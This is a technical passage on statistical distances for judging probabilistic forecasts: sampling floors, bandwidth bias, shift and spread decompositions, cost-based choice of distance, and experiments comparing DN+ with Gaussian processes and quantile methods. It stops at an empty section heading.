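With 50 bins and 3,000 draws, the floor for HD² is 49/24,000, or 0.0020, so the floor for HD is 0.045. With 10 bins the floor for HD is 0.019, and with 200 bins it is 0.091. For small differences the JS divergence in nats equals HD², so the floor for JSD with 50 bins is also 0.045 under SciPy's default logarithms, and 0.054 with base 2.

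The formula assumes at least a few expected draws in every bin. But with a normal truth and fifty equal bins from −4 to 4, the ten outermost bins each have an expected count below one from 3,000 draws. This raises the floor only slightly, to about 0.048.

The HD of a perfect forecast varies from one set of draws to the next. Multiplying the right-hand sum by n gives the chi-squared statistic with k − 1 degrees of freedom, which has a variance of 2(k − 1). For 50 bins and 3,000 draws, a perfect forecast has an HD between about 0.036 and 0.054 in 95% of cases. Averaging over 1,000 inputs removes this scatter but not the floor, so the mean HD of a perfect method is still 0.045.

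For a slightly wrong forecast, the estimated HD² is roughly the true HD² plus the floor. A forecast with a true HD of 0.02 scores about √(0.0004 + 0.0020) = 0.049, which is well within the range of scores for a perfect forecast. The floor hardly matters for the shifted forecast, N(0.5, 1), which scores 0.181 against a true HD of 0.175.

Azzi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Surrogate Modeling of Stochastic Functions*, had only 50 runs per input of a simulator that calculates how radio signals weaken in randomly generated cities, because one run takes more than an hour. They compared three versions of an emulator and warned that the choice of bins influences a histogram comparison, especially for long-tailed distributions. The versions had mean Hellinger distances of 0.14, 0.15 and 0.17, and none of the histogram measures separated them. With 50 independent draws and ten bins, the floor is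 0.15 even against an exactly known truth, though the emulator reused the simulator's random seeds, which probably lowers its floor. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between two CDFs and needs no bins, did separate the versions, rejecting between 1.5% and 12.6% of the emulated distributions.

### What the bandwidth does

A kernel density estimate replaces each draw with a narrow bell curve and averages the curves. The standard deviation of each curve, h, is the bandwidth. Averaged over many sets of draws, the estimate is the density of a forecast draw plus independent noise with standard deviation h, so smoothing makes every forecast look wider than it is.

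Silverman's rule, a common choice, sets the bandwidth h to 1.06 times the sample's standard deviation divided by the fifth root of n. With 3,000 draws from N(0, 1), h is 0.21, and the smoothed forecast has a standard deviation of 1.023 on average. This widening alone gives an HD of 0.011. Random variation raises the floor to between 0.02 and 0.03, about half the floor with 50 bins. A smaller bandwidth reduces the widening but increases the random variation, and HD is 1 again at a bandwidth of zero.

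The rule works well here because the forecast has a single peak. It would work badly if the truth had two equal peaks, at −3 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. The overall standard deviation would be 3.0, so the rule would set h to 0.64 and widen each peak to a standard deviation of 0.67. Even a perfect forecast would then have an HD of 0.51. Smoothing the true density with the same kernel removes this bias. The distance between the two smoothed densities can be smaller than the true distance but, apart from sampling noise, never larger.

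### An exact floor for the energy distance

One of the three averages in the squared energy distance is biased when n draws represent the forecast. There are n² ordered pairs of forecast draws, and n of these pair a draw with itself at distance zero. The average within the sample is therefore too small, by a factor of 1 − 1/n on average. The other two averages have no bias, so

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{ED}^2(F_n,G)\right]=\mathrm{ED}^2(F,G)+\frac{\mathbb{E}|X-X'|}{n},$$

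where Fₙ is the distribution of the n independent draws. This is exact for every n and in any number of dimensions, and it holds for wrong forecasts too. For a perfect forecast only the second term remains.

The CDF formula gives the same answer in one dimension. The sample's empirical CDF, Fₙ(x), has variance F(x)(1 − F(x))/n around the forecast's CDF, F(x). Twice the integral of this variance is E|X−X′|/n, because E|X−X′| = 2∫F(x)(1 − F(x))dx.

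For a normal forecast, E|X−X′| is 1.128 times its standard deviation σ. With σ = 1 and n = 3,000, the squared floor is 0.00038, and its square root is 0.019. The average ED of a perfect forecast is slightly lower, because the average of a square root is less than the square root of the average.

With few draws, the extra term can change how forecasts rank. A perfect forecast with ten draws has an expected squared energy distance of 0.113, twice the 0.056 calculated for the too-wide forecast from its formula. The term also grows with the forecast's spread, so it favors overconfident forecasts. When the truth is N(0, 1) and each forecast N(0, σ²) has ten draws, σ = 0.83 gives the lowest expected squared distance. With 3,000 draws, the best σ is 0.9993.

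The U-statistic option in dcor leaves out the self-pairs, which removes the extra term. The default, the V-statistic, includes them. Grosso and colleagues give the same correction for the squared maximum mean discrepancy with any kernel. The corrected estimate equals the true squared distance on average, so for a perfect forecast it averages zero and must sometimes be negative. For example, with forecast draws {0, 2} and true draws {1, 3}, the average distance between the samples is 1.5. With self-pairs, the average distance within each sample is 1 and the estimate is 2 × 1.5 − 1 − 1 = 1. Without them, the average is 2 and the estimate is 2 × 1.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.

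A negative estimate has no real square root, and replacing it with zero brings back part of the bias. It is better to average the corrected squared values over all inputs before taking a square root, if one is needed.

### The floor for W1

W1 is the integral of |Fₙ(x) − G(x)|. For a perfect forecast and many draws, the gap at x is approximately normal with mean zero and variance F(x)(1 − F(x))/n. The average absolute value of such a variable is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, which gives

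$$\mathbb{E}[W_1(F_n,F)]\approx\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}}\int\sqrt{F(x)(1-F(x))}\,dx.$$

For a normal truth the integral is 1.615σ, so the floor is 1.29σ/√n, or 0.0235σ with 3,000 draws. Extending the result from single points to the whole integral requires the scaled gap, √n(Fₙ − F), to converge as a curve. *On parameter estimation with the Wasserstein distance* (2017) gives the condition for this convergence, which is that the square root of the probability that the outcome exceeds t in absolute value has a finite integral over t.

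The floor for the squared energy distance simply adds to the true value, but the floor for W1 does not. The shifted forecast's CDF lies below the true CDF almost everywhere, so the empirical CDF's random deviations above and below the forecast's CDF nearly cancel, and W1 averages very close to its true value of 0.5. The floor matters where the two CDFs nearly coincide.

Bobkov and Ledoux (2020), in *One-Dimensional Empirical Measures, Order Statistics, and Kantorovich Transport Distances*, prove that the expected W1 falls at the rate 1/√n exactly when the integral above is finite. It can never fall faster, and for some distributions with a finite mean it falls arbitrarily slowly. Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, give a heavy-tailed example. If the density falls off like |x| to the power −2.5, the mean is finite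 but the variance is not. A sample often contains nothing from the far tail, which adds to W1 because the missing probability has to be moved a long way. The floor then falls no faster than n to the power −1/3, so halving it takes at least eight times as many draws, instead of four times as many at the 1/√n rate. The floor of the squared energy distance is still E|X−X′|/n, which requires only a finite mean.

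The second-order distance W2 is more sensitive to the extreme draws, even when the truth is normal. Berthet and Fort (2020), in *Exact rate of convergence of the mean Wasserstein distance*, show that its floor approaches σ√(log log n/n). At n = 3,000 this formula gives 0.026σ, but it is accurate only for enormous samples. Adding the next terms of an expansion they quote raises the value to 0.033σ.

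### When the truth is also a sample

If m simulator runs stand in for the truth, the true CDF also becomes a step function with its own random error. The squared energy distance gains another exact term, E|Y−Y′|/m. In the approximate floors for HD, JSD and W1, 1/n becomes 1/n + 1/m. Grosso and colleagues call the two-sample case strictly more general, because it becomes a comparison with a known distribution as one sample grows without limit.

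The table gives the floors for a truth of N(0, 1) and 3,000 forecast draws. For each floor in the second column, the last column gives the mean shift that would produce the same distance if the forecast had a formula.

| Distance | Floor, truth known | Floor, truth has 3,000 draws | Mean shift with the same distance as the first floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HD, 50 bins | 0.045 | 0.064 | 0.13 |
| JSD, 50 bins, base 2 | 0.054 | 0.077 | 0.13 |
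| W1 | 0.0235 | 0.033 | 0.024 |
| ED | 0.019 | 0.027 | 0.026 |

Dropping the self-pairs in both samples removes both extra terms from the squared energy distance. W1 has no equally simple exact correction.

These formulas assume that the draws are independent. If every value in a sample of 3,000 appears twice, its floor is that of a sample of 1,500 independent draws. The formulas also assume that the two samples are independent of each other. Berthet and Fort found that W2 between two correlated normal samples falls at the ordinary rate of 1/√n, without the slow logarithmic factor.

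### Outcomes with several components

For outcomes with d components, the floor of W1 falls much more slowly. Fournier and Guillin give a short argument for a truth that is uniform on a cube of side 1. They divide the cube into n equal cells of width n^(−1/d). Some draws share a cell, so about 37% of the cells receive none. The true probability in each empty cell has to come from draws outside it, and most of that probability lies a sizeable fraction of a cell's width from the boundary. W1 is therefore at least a constant times the width of a cell.

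Halving the floor takes eight times as many draws in three dimensions and 1,024 times as many in ten. In two dimensions the rate is 1/√n with an extra logarithmic factor. *Quantified Cramér-Wold Continuity Theorem for the Kantorovich Transport Distance* (2024) also notes that the rate for the uniform distribution cannot be better than n^(−1/d).

*Convergence of the empirical measure in expected Wasserstein distance* (Fournier, 2022) gives explicit upper limits on the expected W1 between a set of draws and the distribution they come from. The limits hold for any distribution inside a cube of side 1, with the distance between two points measured by their largest difference in any component. With 3,000 draws, the expected W1 is at most 0.044 in one dimension, 0.26 in three and 0.75 in nine. W1 cannot exceed 1 in this cube, so the limit in nine dimensions is not very informative. The constants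 are also cautious. In one dimension, the variance of the empirical distribution function gives a limit of 0.5/√n, or 0.009 for 3,000 draws. Fournier mentions earlier results in which the rate of convergence depends on the true dimension of the distribution, which is lower when the outcomes lie close to a curve or surface.

The energy distance has a floor of E|X−X′|/n in every dimension, and only E|X−X′|, the average distance between two draws, grows with dimension. For ten independent standard normal components that average is 4.36, so with 3,000 draws the ED floor is √(4.36/3,000) ≈ 0.038, twice the value for one component. This slow growth makes the energy distance far easier to estimate from draws, but 3,000 points still don't closely reproduce a ten-dimensional distribution. A sparse sample differs from the truth most in fine detail, to which the energy distance gives little weight.

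### Approximating the forecast before comparing it

Sometimes the user knows more about the forecast than its draws. Krüger, Lerch and colleagues (2019), in *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output*, studied Bayesian models that average over uncertain parameters. A simulation algorithm, Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), produces a long series of parameter values θ₁, …, θₘ, and each value implies a forecast distribution with a known formula. They compared four ways to turn this output into one forecast:

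- the empirical CDF, which is the staircase formed by one outcome drawn for each θ;
- a kernel density estimate from the same outcomes, with Silverman's rule;
- a single normal distribution with the mean and variance of those outcomes;
- the mixture of parameters, which skips the outcome draws and averages the m forecast distributions themselves.

They measured the error of each approximation F̂ by two score divergences, each of which is the expected penalty of F̂ under a scoring rule minus that of the exact forecast. The divergence is the Cramér distance for the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) and the Kullback–Leibler divergence for the logarithmic score. They proved that the Cramér distance of the empirical CDF and of the mixture falls to zero as m grows, whenever the exact forecast has a finite mean. Their proofs for the logarithmic score need much stricter conditions. The error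 of the single normal distribution does not fall to zero under either score unless the exact forecast is normal.

In a simulation with 1,000 repetitions, the exact forecast was a Student t distribution with 14 degrees of freedom, and successive parameter values were correlated, as in real MCMC output. The mixture performed best by a wide margin. With 150 parameter values, it had a lower median Cramér distance than the kernel estimate with 20,000 draws, and 50 were enough under the logarithmic score. The kernel estimate and the empirical CDF performed similarly on the Cramér distance. The kernel estimate's Kullback–Leibler divergence varied greatly between repetitions, even with large samples. The empirical CDF has no density, so its logarithmic score is undefined.

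The simulation favors the mixture, because the exact forecast was an average of normal distributions. A second test used real forecasts of quarterly US GDP growth over 74 quarters from 1996 to 2014. The exact forecast was unknown in this test, so Krüger and colleagues compared average scores across 16 independent simulation runs. The mixture's scores varied least from run to run and tended to be the best. The kernel estimate had a worse CRPS than the empirical CDF.

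For HD and JSD, the mixture also supplies a density directly, with no need for bins or a bandwidth. The poor results of the kernel estimate carry over to these distances only in part, because HD and JSD are bounded, whereas the Kullback–Leibler divergence reacts strongly to small errors in the tails. When a method can produce only outcomes, as a simulator does, the empirical CDF with W1 or ED is the simplest choice.

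Krüger and colleagues consider small-sample corrections important for weather ensembles of 10 to 50 members but less useful for MCMC output, which has thousands of draws and to which more can easily be added. The corrections also require independent draws, which MCMC does not produce.

### Calculating and reporting the floor

1. Calculate the floor at each input from the formulas above, or simulate it. To simulate it, draw n values from the true distribution, pass them through the same code as the forecast, and repeat this a few hundred times. The mean is the floor and the 95th percentile is a sensible threshold for calling a forecast imperfect. Simulation covers any choice of bins or bandwidth, and it also reveals many coding errors.
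2. Choose n so that the floor is small compared with the differences that matter, and use the same n for every method. For a truth of N(0, 1), a floor of 0.01 takes about 11,300 draws for ED, 16,600 for W1 and 61,000 for HD with 50 bins.
3. Report the floor and n beside the distance, for example "ED 0.031, floor 0.019, 3,000 draws". A reader can then subtract the squares and estimate that the forecast's own ED is about 0.024.

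## How the four distances respond to the same forecast errors

The table gives the four distances from the truth, N(0, 1), for the shifted forecast, N(0.5, 1), the too-wide forecast, N(0, 1.5²), and the stray-mass forecast, which puts 1% of its probability near 20. In the last row, that 1% is near 200 instead.

| Forecast | JSD | HD | W1 | ED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted | 0.209 | 0.175 | 0.500 | 0.374 |
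| Too-wide | 0.230 | 0.198 | 0.399 | 0.236 |
| Stray mass at 20 | 0.071 | 0.071 | 0.200 | 0.061 |
| Stray mass at 200 | 0.071 | 0.071 | 2.000 | 0.199 |

Only numbers in the same column can be compared, because the four distances have different scales. The too-wide forecast is worse than the shifted one by JSD and HD, but better by W1 and ED. With the stray mass at 200, the stray-mass forecast is the worst of the three forecasts by W1 but still the best by the other three distances.

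### A shift compared with a wider spread

The shifted and too-wide forecasts misplace almost the same amount of probability, but in different parts of the distribution. Their total variation distances from the truth are 0.197 and 0.194.

HD is large when one density is many times the other, which happens mostly in the tails. At x = 3, the too-wide density is 8 times the true density, and the shifted density is 4 times it. Outcomes more than 2 away from zero have a true probability of 4.6%, but the too-wide forecast gives them 18.2%. These outcomes account for 72% of the too-wide forecast's HD² but only 28% of the shifted forecast's. JSD behaves the same way.

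W1 and ED depend on the gap between the CDFs. The shifted forecast's CDF is below the true CDF everywhere, and the gap reaches 0.197. The too-wide forecast's CDF crosses the true CDF at zero, and the gap never exceeds 0.097 on either side, because the extra probability in each tail only has to move back towards the centre without crossing zero. These smaller gaps extend further into the tails, so the area between the curves, which is W1, is still 80% of the shifted forecast's. ED squares the gaps before adding them up, which reduces the share to 40%, so the too-wide forecast does even better by ED than by W1.

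The table shows how large an error in the mean gives the same distance as an error of b in the standard deviation, when the forecast is normal and the truth is N(0, 1).

| Distance | Equivalent mean error when b is very small | Equivalent mean error for the too-wide forecast (b = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| HD | 1.41b | 0.57 |
| JSD | 1.41b | 0.55 |
| W1 | 0.80b | 0.40 |
| ED | 0.71b | 0.32 |

Langmore (2025), in *Moment Expansions of the Energy Distance*, found that the squared energy distance between two similar distributions is more sensitive to a difference in means than to a difference in covariances, and that this does not depend on the number of dimensions. A model trained to minimise it should therefore match the mean more closely than the variance. The size of the effect depends on how we measure spread. Langmore uses the difference in variances, which makes the spread term look negligible.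 For two normals whose means differ by a small amount a and whose standard deviations, both close to σ, differ by b, the squared energy distance is approximately

$$\mathrm{ED}^2\approx\frac{a^2+b^2/2}{\sigma\sqrt\pi}.$$

A squared error in the mean therefore counts only twice as much as an equal squared error in the standard deviation.

Errors in correlation can count for much less than errors in variance. When the distributions are nearly spherical, Langmore's expansion measures an error in the covariance matrix by twice the sum of its squared entries plus the square of the sum of its diagonal entries. For an outcome with 100 components, this measure is about 26 times as large when every variance is wrong by the same small amount as when every covariance between neighbouring components is wrong by that amount. The difference arises because only the variance errors are added together before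 squaring.

The density distances also treat overconfidence and underconfidence alike. A forecast of N(0, 0.67²), which is 1.5 times too narrow, has the same HD and JSD as the too-wide forecast. Its W1 of 0.27 and ED of 0.19 are lower than those of the too-wide forecast, because a narrow forecast puts little probability far from the truth. W1 and ED alone are therefore a poor choice for a user who worries more about overconfidence than vagueness.

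### Stray mass: how much and how far

Suppose a forecast is perfect except that a small share ε of its probability lies a distance L away, far outside the true distribution. Each distance then follows a simple rule:

| Distance | Approximate value | Effect of doubling ε | Effect of doubling L |
|---|---|---|---|
| HD and JSD | √(ε/2) | × 1.41 | None |
| W1 | εL | × 2 | × 2 |
| ED | ε√(2L) | × 2 | × 1.41 |

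The density distances grow with the square root of the stray mass ε, so they are sensitive to very small stray masses. One stray draw in 10,000 gives an HD of 0.007 wherever it lands. ED squares the gap between the CDFs of the truth and the forecast, which is only ε high, so a small stray mass adds little to ED even when it lands far away.

The stray-mass forecast scores as badly as the shifted forecast under W1 if its stray 1% lies 50 units away, and under ED if it lies about 700 units away. Under HD, it scores better than the shifted forecast however far away the stray 1% lies, and the two score the same only if the stray share rises to 6%.

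HD stops depending on where the stray mass lies only once that mass no longer overlaps the true distribution. If the stray 1% is centred at 1 instead of 20, it overlaps most of the true distribution and HD falls from 0.071 to 0.005.

*Measuring Disagreement in Probabilistic and Density Forecasts* (Cumings-Menon, Shin and Sill, 2021) measures disagreement between economic forecasters with the Wasserstein distance because it depends on how far apart two forecasts are even when they do not overlap.

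The choice of distance also changes which imperfect forecast is best. Bellemare and colleagues took a true distribution on the values 0, 1 and 10 and allowed only forecasts that give 1 and 10 equal probability. The forecasts that minimise W1 and the Cramér distance put too little probability on 0. An error in the CDF between 1 and 10 extends over nine units, while an error between 0 and 1 extends over only one, so reducing the error between 1 and 10 matters more. Minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence gives 0 exactly its true probability.

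### Ripples and spikes

Suppose the truth is uniform between 0 and 1 and the forecast has density 1 + cos(2πkx), which makes k full waves across the range. The average of √(1 + cos(2πkx)) is 2√2/π, or 0.900, for every positive whole number k, so HD² is 0.0997 and HD is 0.316 however fine the waves are. JSD is also the same for every k, at 0.358.

The forecast's CDF differs from the true one by

$$F(x)-x=\frac{\sin(2\pi kx)}{2\pi k}.$$

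The average of |sin| over full waves is 2/π, so W1 = 1/(π²k). The average of sin² is ½, so ED = 1/(2πk). Both distances shrink as the ripples get finer.

| Waves, k | HD | JSD | W1 | ED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.316 | 0.358 | 0.101 | 0.159 |
| 10 | 0.316 | 0.358 | 0.010 | 0.016 |
| 100 | 0.316 | 0.358 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

About 32% of the probability is in the wrong place for every k, but it only has to move from a crest to the nearest trough. As k grows, the forecast probability of any fixed interval approaches the true one. *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* explains that W1 on a bounded range tends to zero exactly when the distributions converge weakly, which means that the average of every continuous function of the outcome converges. Convergence in HD is equivalent to convergence in total variation, a stricter requirement that isn't met here because, for every k, the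 regions where the forecast density exceeds 1 have a combined probability of 50% under the truth and 82% under the forecast.

Whether this error matters depends on how finely the user can observe or act on the outcome. Suppose k is 10 and an instrument adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The noise reduces the ripples to 0.7% of their original height, and the HD between the forecast and true distributions of the instrument reading is about 0.002, ignoring the ends of the range. A histogram with ten equal bins hides the error completely, because each bin contains exactly one of the ten waves and the binned HD is zero.

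A spike is a more common error of the same kind. If a forecast puts 90% of its probability on N(0, 1) and 10% in a peak at zero with a standard deviation of 0.01, its HD is 0.154, its W1 is 0.08 and its ED is 0.07. If the peak narrows to a single point, W1 and ED barely change, but HD rises to 0.227, higher than for both the shifted and the too-wide forecasts. In a rainfall forecast, a spike at zero can correctly represent the chance of a dry day, and HD then has to be calculated from the probability of a dry day and the density of the positive amounts.

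### Splitting a distance into shift and spread

A single distance value does not show whether a forecast is too high or too wide. Resin and colleagues split W1 and the Cramér distance each into four non-negative parts that sum to it: shift up, shift down, more spread and less spread.

The W1 split starts from the central-interval formula, which averages the errors in the interval endpoints over all coverage levels. At each level, the spread part is the difference between the two intervals' lengths. The shift part is twice the distance one interval would have to move to lie inside the other, so it is zero if one already does. The two parts add up to the total error in the two endpoints.

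Their main example compares N(1, 2) with N(0, 1). Their notation makes 2 the variance, but the coverage levels they report for the example fit a standard deviation of 2. With that standard deviation, three of the comparisons are:

| Coverage | True interval | Forecast interval | Total endpoint error | Shift up | More spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.13 to 0.13 | 0.75 to 1.25 | 2.00 | 1.75 | 0.25 |
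| 50% | −0.67 to 0.67 | −0.35 to 2.35 | 2.00 | 0.65 | 1.35 |
| 90% | −1.64 to 1.64 | −2.29 to 4.29 | 3.29 | 0 | 3.29 |

At coverage levels above 68%, the true interval lies inside the forecast interval, so the whole error counts as spread. Averaging the error over all levels and halving it gives a W1 of 1.167, of which 0.369 comes from the upward shift and 0.798 from the extra spread.

The Cramér distance also compares intervals at different coverage levels. The true 40% interval, for example, runs from −0.52 to 0.52. Compared with it, only forecast intervals with coverage between 21% and 40% contribute to spread, because they are longer despite having lower coverage. Forecast intervals with higher coverage would normally be longer, so their extra length is not evidence of error. All forecast intervals with coverage below 55% contribute to shift. Over all pairs of levels, the Cramér distance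 is 0.267, with 0.175 from shift and 0.092 from spread.

Spread therefore makes up 68% of W1 but 34% of the Cramér distance. If 2 is the variance, the shares are 33% and 8%. Resin and colleagues prove that for two normals the share of spread is never larger in the Cramér distance than in W1, and they conjecture the same for all single-peaked distributions. It does not hold for all symmetric distributions, though they describe counterexamples as rare.

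They also prove that, for distributions that differ only in location and scale, no other split meets a short list of natural conditions. One condition is that moving a forecast up or down leaves the spread parts unchanged. For the Cramér distance, the proof also requires symmetry.

Both spread parts can be positive at once. When a uniform forecast between −1.6 and 1.6 is compared with N(0, 1), the more-spread part is 0.065 and the less-spread part is 0.063, because the forecast's central intervals are too long at some coverage levels and too short at others. The split has no separate part for differences in shape.

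The stray-mass forecast shows why the labels need care. Of its W1 of 0.200, only 0.008 is shift up and 0.192 is more spread, because the stray mass lengthens a few central intervals and hardly moves the rest. Its mean, however, is too high by the full 0.200. Sauerberg (2026), in *The Wasserstein Distance for Mortality Comparisons*, gives a different exact split. Let P be the area where one CDF is above the other and N the area where it is below. Then

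$$W_1=|\text{error in the mean}|+2\min(P,N).$$

The second term is zero for the stray-mass forecast, and the first is zero for the too-wide one.

Sauerberg applied this identity to 69,188 pairs of life tables from 1990 to 2020, comparing distributions of age at death. The curves crossed in 59.8% of pairs, but the smaller area was usually very small, so W1 added little information beyond the difference in life expectancy. A forecaster can make the same check by comparing W1 with the error in the mean before calculating anything more complex.

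*Wasserstein Target Diagram for Model Evaluation* (2026) uses a third split, which applies to the squared second-order distance W2²:

$$W_2^2=(\mu_F-\mu_G)^2+(\sigma_F-\sigma_G)^2+2\sigma_F\sigma_G(1-\rho).$$

Here ρ is the correlation between the two quantile functions, and the last term measures the difference in shape. The stray-mass forecast has a W2² of about 3.0, of which 1% comes from the mean, half from the standard deviation and the rest from shape. Resin and colleagues object that such splits compare only summary statistics, but under their own split the stray mass would not count as a difference in shape.

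HD has no such split because it does not depend on the order of the outcomes or the distances between them. If we cut the line into pieces and rearrange them in the same way for the forecast and the truth, HD stays the same, but a forecast that was too high may now be too low or too wide. No part of HD can therefore measure an upward shift. Two normals are an exception, because the logarithm of their overlap is the sum of a term for the means and a term for the standard deviations. In the example with a standard deviation of 2, the term for the standard deviations accounts for 69% of the total.

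### Climate models and inflation surveys

Resin and colleagues used the split to re-examine 29 climate models that earlier work had ranked by their average Cramér distance. The outcome was the highest temperature in each June, July and August from 1979 to 2005, in 136 grid cells covering Europe. They compared each model's distribution with the observed one in each cell, then averaged the results over the cells.

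For most models, the shift in one direction was much larger than in the other, so the model was too hot or too cold across most of Europe. The exception was HadGEM2-ES, whose upward and downward shifts were similar in size, so it was too hot in some cells and too cold in others. The average error in the mean would have hidden this.

The models' distributions were also consistently wider than the observed ones. This extra width made up a substantial part of W1 for some models but was largely negligible in the Cramér distance, so the two distances ranked the models differently. HadCM3, which had a large spread component, ranked considerably worse by W1 than by the Cramér distance. HadGEM2-CC and CCSM4 ranked fourth and sixth by W1, but sixth and fourth by the Cramér distance.

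The observed distributions are samples, so part of each distance is sampling noise. Three months over 27 summers give 81 values per cell. If the model also supplied 81 values, and all the values were independent and roughly normal, even a perfect model would have a W1 of about 0.2 standard deviations. But this noise should not make nearly all the models' distributions too wide, so the finding about spread is more reliable than small differences in rank.

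Their second application has a known cause of error. In an online experiment, people gave the probability that future inflation would fall in each of a set of bins, and the experimenters randomly varied the bins. Resin and colleagues compared the average forecast under each version with the average under the standard bins.

| Change to the bins | W1 | Share of W1 from spread | Cramér distance | Share from spread |
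|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved up by 12 points | 2.03 | 20% | 0.206 | 4% |
| Moved down by 12 points | 4.56 | 60% | 0.820 | 35% |
| Stretched by a factor of 4 | 5.06 | 93% | 0.488 | 75% |

Moving the bins mostly moved the answers in the same direction, and widening the bins mostly widened the answers. Moving the bins down by 12 points also added a great deal of spread. Inflation was high at the time, so many respondents put their probability in the open-ended top bin, where its position has to be assumed. The split describes how two distributions differ, but finding the cause requires knowing how the forecasts were made.

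### Matching the distance to the user's costs

*Fundamentals of Stein's method* (2011) expresses each of total variation, W1 and the largest gap between two CDFs as the largest error in an expected value over some class of functions. A user can therefore choose a distance whose class contains their loss functions.

If the cost depends on whether an event happens, and the event could be any set of outcomes, HD or JSD is suitable. For example, a festival that loses a fixed £10,000 when the wind exceeds a safe limit can use either one. If HD is 0.1, the error in the festival's expected loss is at most about £1,400. If the cost grows with the size of the outcome and has no upper limit, W1 is the distance that guarantees a limit on the error in expected cost.

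Many users need only one quantile of the forecast. Wick, Kerzel and colleagues (2020), in *Demand Forecasting of Individual Probability Density Functions with Machine Learning*, describe a retailer that pays b for each unit of unmet demand and h for each unsold unit. The cheapest order is the quantile of demand at b/(b + h). Suppose demand, measured from its usual level, is N(0, 1), and h is 1. A retailer that trusts a wrong forecast pays the following extra cost on average:

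| Cost of a missing unit, b | Quantile ordered | Shifted | Too-wide | Stray mass at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.098 | 0 | 0.0001 |
| 9 | 90% | 0.176 | 0.272 | 0.002 |
| 199 | 99.5% | 0.242 | 0.974 | 17.1 |

The too-wide forecast adds no cost when b is 1, because its median is correct. When b is 9, ranking the three forecasts by cost gives the same order as HD. When b is 199, the retailer with the stray-mass forecast orders 20 units above the usual level, and none of the four distances ranks the forecasts in the order of their costs. A user with a single known cost ratio is better off calculating the extra cost directly than using a distance.

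ED is useful when a forecast serves many users with different cost ratios. Set b + h = 1 for every retailer, and write q for the quantile that a retailer orders. If it orders y instead of the best quantity, its extra cost is the area between the true CDF and the level q, from the best quantity to y. A given point y lies between the best order and the forecast's order for every q between F(y) and G(y). Integrating |G(y) − q| over those values of q gives ½(F(y) − G(y))². Integrating over y then gives the average extra cost when q is spread evenly between 0 and 1:

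$$\tfrac12\int\left(F(y)-G(y)\right)^2dy=\tfrac14\,\mathrm{ED}^2.$$

This is 0.035 for the shifted forecast and 0.014 for the too-wide one, so the too-wide forecast leads to a smaller loss for these users as a group.

Wick and colleagues chose W1 over the JS divergence to check whether their forecasts were calibrated, because W1 is linear near zero and so more sensitive to small errors. This is a good reason to avoid the JS divergence, which grows with the square of a small error, but not the JS distance, which is also nearly linear.

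Getter, Bessac and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical treatment of convolutional neural network super-resolution of inland surface wind*, chose JSD because its range from 0 to 1 is easier to interpret than the unbounded range of W1. They compared predicted and reference wind speeds within areas 100 km across, some much windier than others. If a forecast overstates every wind speed by 10%, and the wind in one area is always three times as strong as in another, JSD is the same in both. The power in the wind grows with the cube of its speed, so the error in power is 27 times as large in the windier area. A wind farm operator would do better to convert the speeds into power before calculating W1, because the operator's income depends on power.

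## Experiments in which the true distribution was known

Kanazawa and Gupta scored the same forecasts with JSD, HD, W1 and ED, so their experiments show how far the four distances agree. They tested a neural network called DN+, which takes an input x and a random number and returns one draw of y. Feeding it the same x with many random numbers gives many draws from its forecast. They trained it on the energy score, which is the average distance from the draws to the observed outcome minus half the average distance between the draws. The first term pulls the draws towards the outcome, and the second keeps them from collapsing onto one value. Lowering the average score also lowers the squared energy distance from the truth.

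### Two problems with opposite winners

The normal problem is the regression example used above, a curve plus normal noise, with 200 training points. At each of 200 evenly spaced inputs, Kanazawa and Gupta took 3,000 draws from DN+, calculated the four distances from the true distribution, and averaged each distance over the inputs. They compared DN+ with three established methods. LightGBM (a library of boosted decision trees) and quantile regression forests predict quantiles, while Gaussian process regression always forecasts a normal distribution.

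The Gaussian process did best, and DN+ did better than both quantile methods. The true distribution here is normal with the same spread at every input, which is what a standard Gaussian process assumes.

The three-curve problem has no such match. A third of its 3,000 training points lie around each of the curves y = x, y = cos x and y = −cos x, with noise of standard deviation 0.15. The true distribution has peaks at −1, 0 and 1 at x = 0, but two of the curves cross at x = 0.74, leaving two peaks. With 10,000 draws at each of 100 inputs, DN+ had the lowest average on all four distances, and the Gaussian process came last. An earlier version of the network, which simply joined the random number to the input, gave badly distorted forecasts on these data.

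The four distances agree on the ranking but not on the size of the Gaussian process's failure. If it had found the correct mean and variance at x = 0, it would have forecast N(0, 0.83²), whose HD from the true three-peaked distribution is 0.43, W1 0.19 and ED 0.17. When the truth is normal, a normal forecast with the right spread needs an error of 1.3 standard deviations in its mean to reach the same HD, but only about a quarter of a standard deviation to reach the same W1 or ED. HD heavily penalises the probability that the forecast puts in the gaps between the peaks, but W1 and ED penalise it only lightly because it is never far from a peak.

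### Smoothing the quantile forecasts

LightGBM and the quantile regression forests produced 51 quantiles at each input, which Kanazawa and Gupta had to convert into densities. About 2% of the probability lies between neighbouring quantiles, so the density there is roughly 0.02 divided by the gap between them. A small error in a quantile that halves the gap doubles the density. The resulting densities were so spiky that Kanazawa and Gupta smoothed them with a Gaussian filter.

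The filter hardly matters for W1 and ED, which can be computed directly from the quantiles. A filter with standard deviation h moves probability by 0.8h on average, so it changes W1 by at most that much. It affects JSD and HD far more, by an amount that varies with the problem. With h = 0.1, smoothing would give a perfect forecast an HD of 0.015 on the normal problem and 0.091 on the three-curve problem, where the peaks are narrow. The lead of DN+ over the quantile methods is therefore more reliable on W1 and ED than on JSD and HD.

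### Inputs outside the training data

Kanazawa and Gupta also trained DN+ on the three-curve data with four different activation functions, the nonlinear steps inside the network. All four versions had similar distances from the truth between −π/2 and π/2, where the training points lay. Beyond that range their forecasts differed drastically, and only one version spread its probability widely. Kanazawa and Gupta preferred that version because forecasts should be uncertain where there is no data.

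If the three curves continue outside the training range, the true distribution still has narrow peaks there. A cautious, wide forecast would then score worse on a distance from the truth than a confident extrapolation that happened to follow the curves. Averages over inputs should therefore include only the region that the training data cover, and forecasts elsewhere need a separate check.

### Two outputs at once

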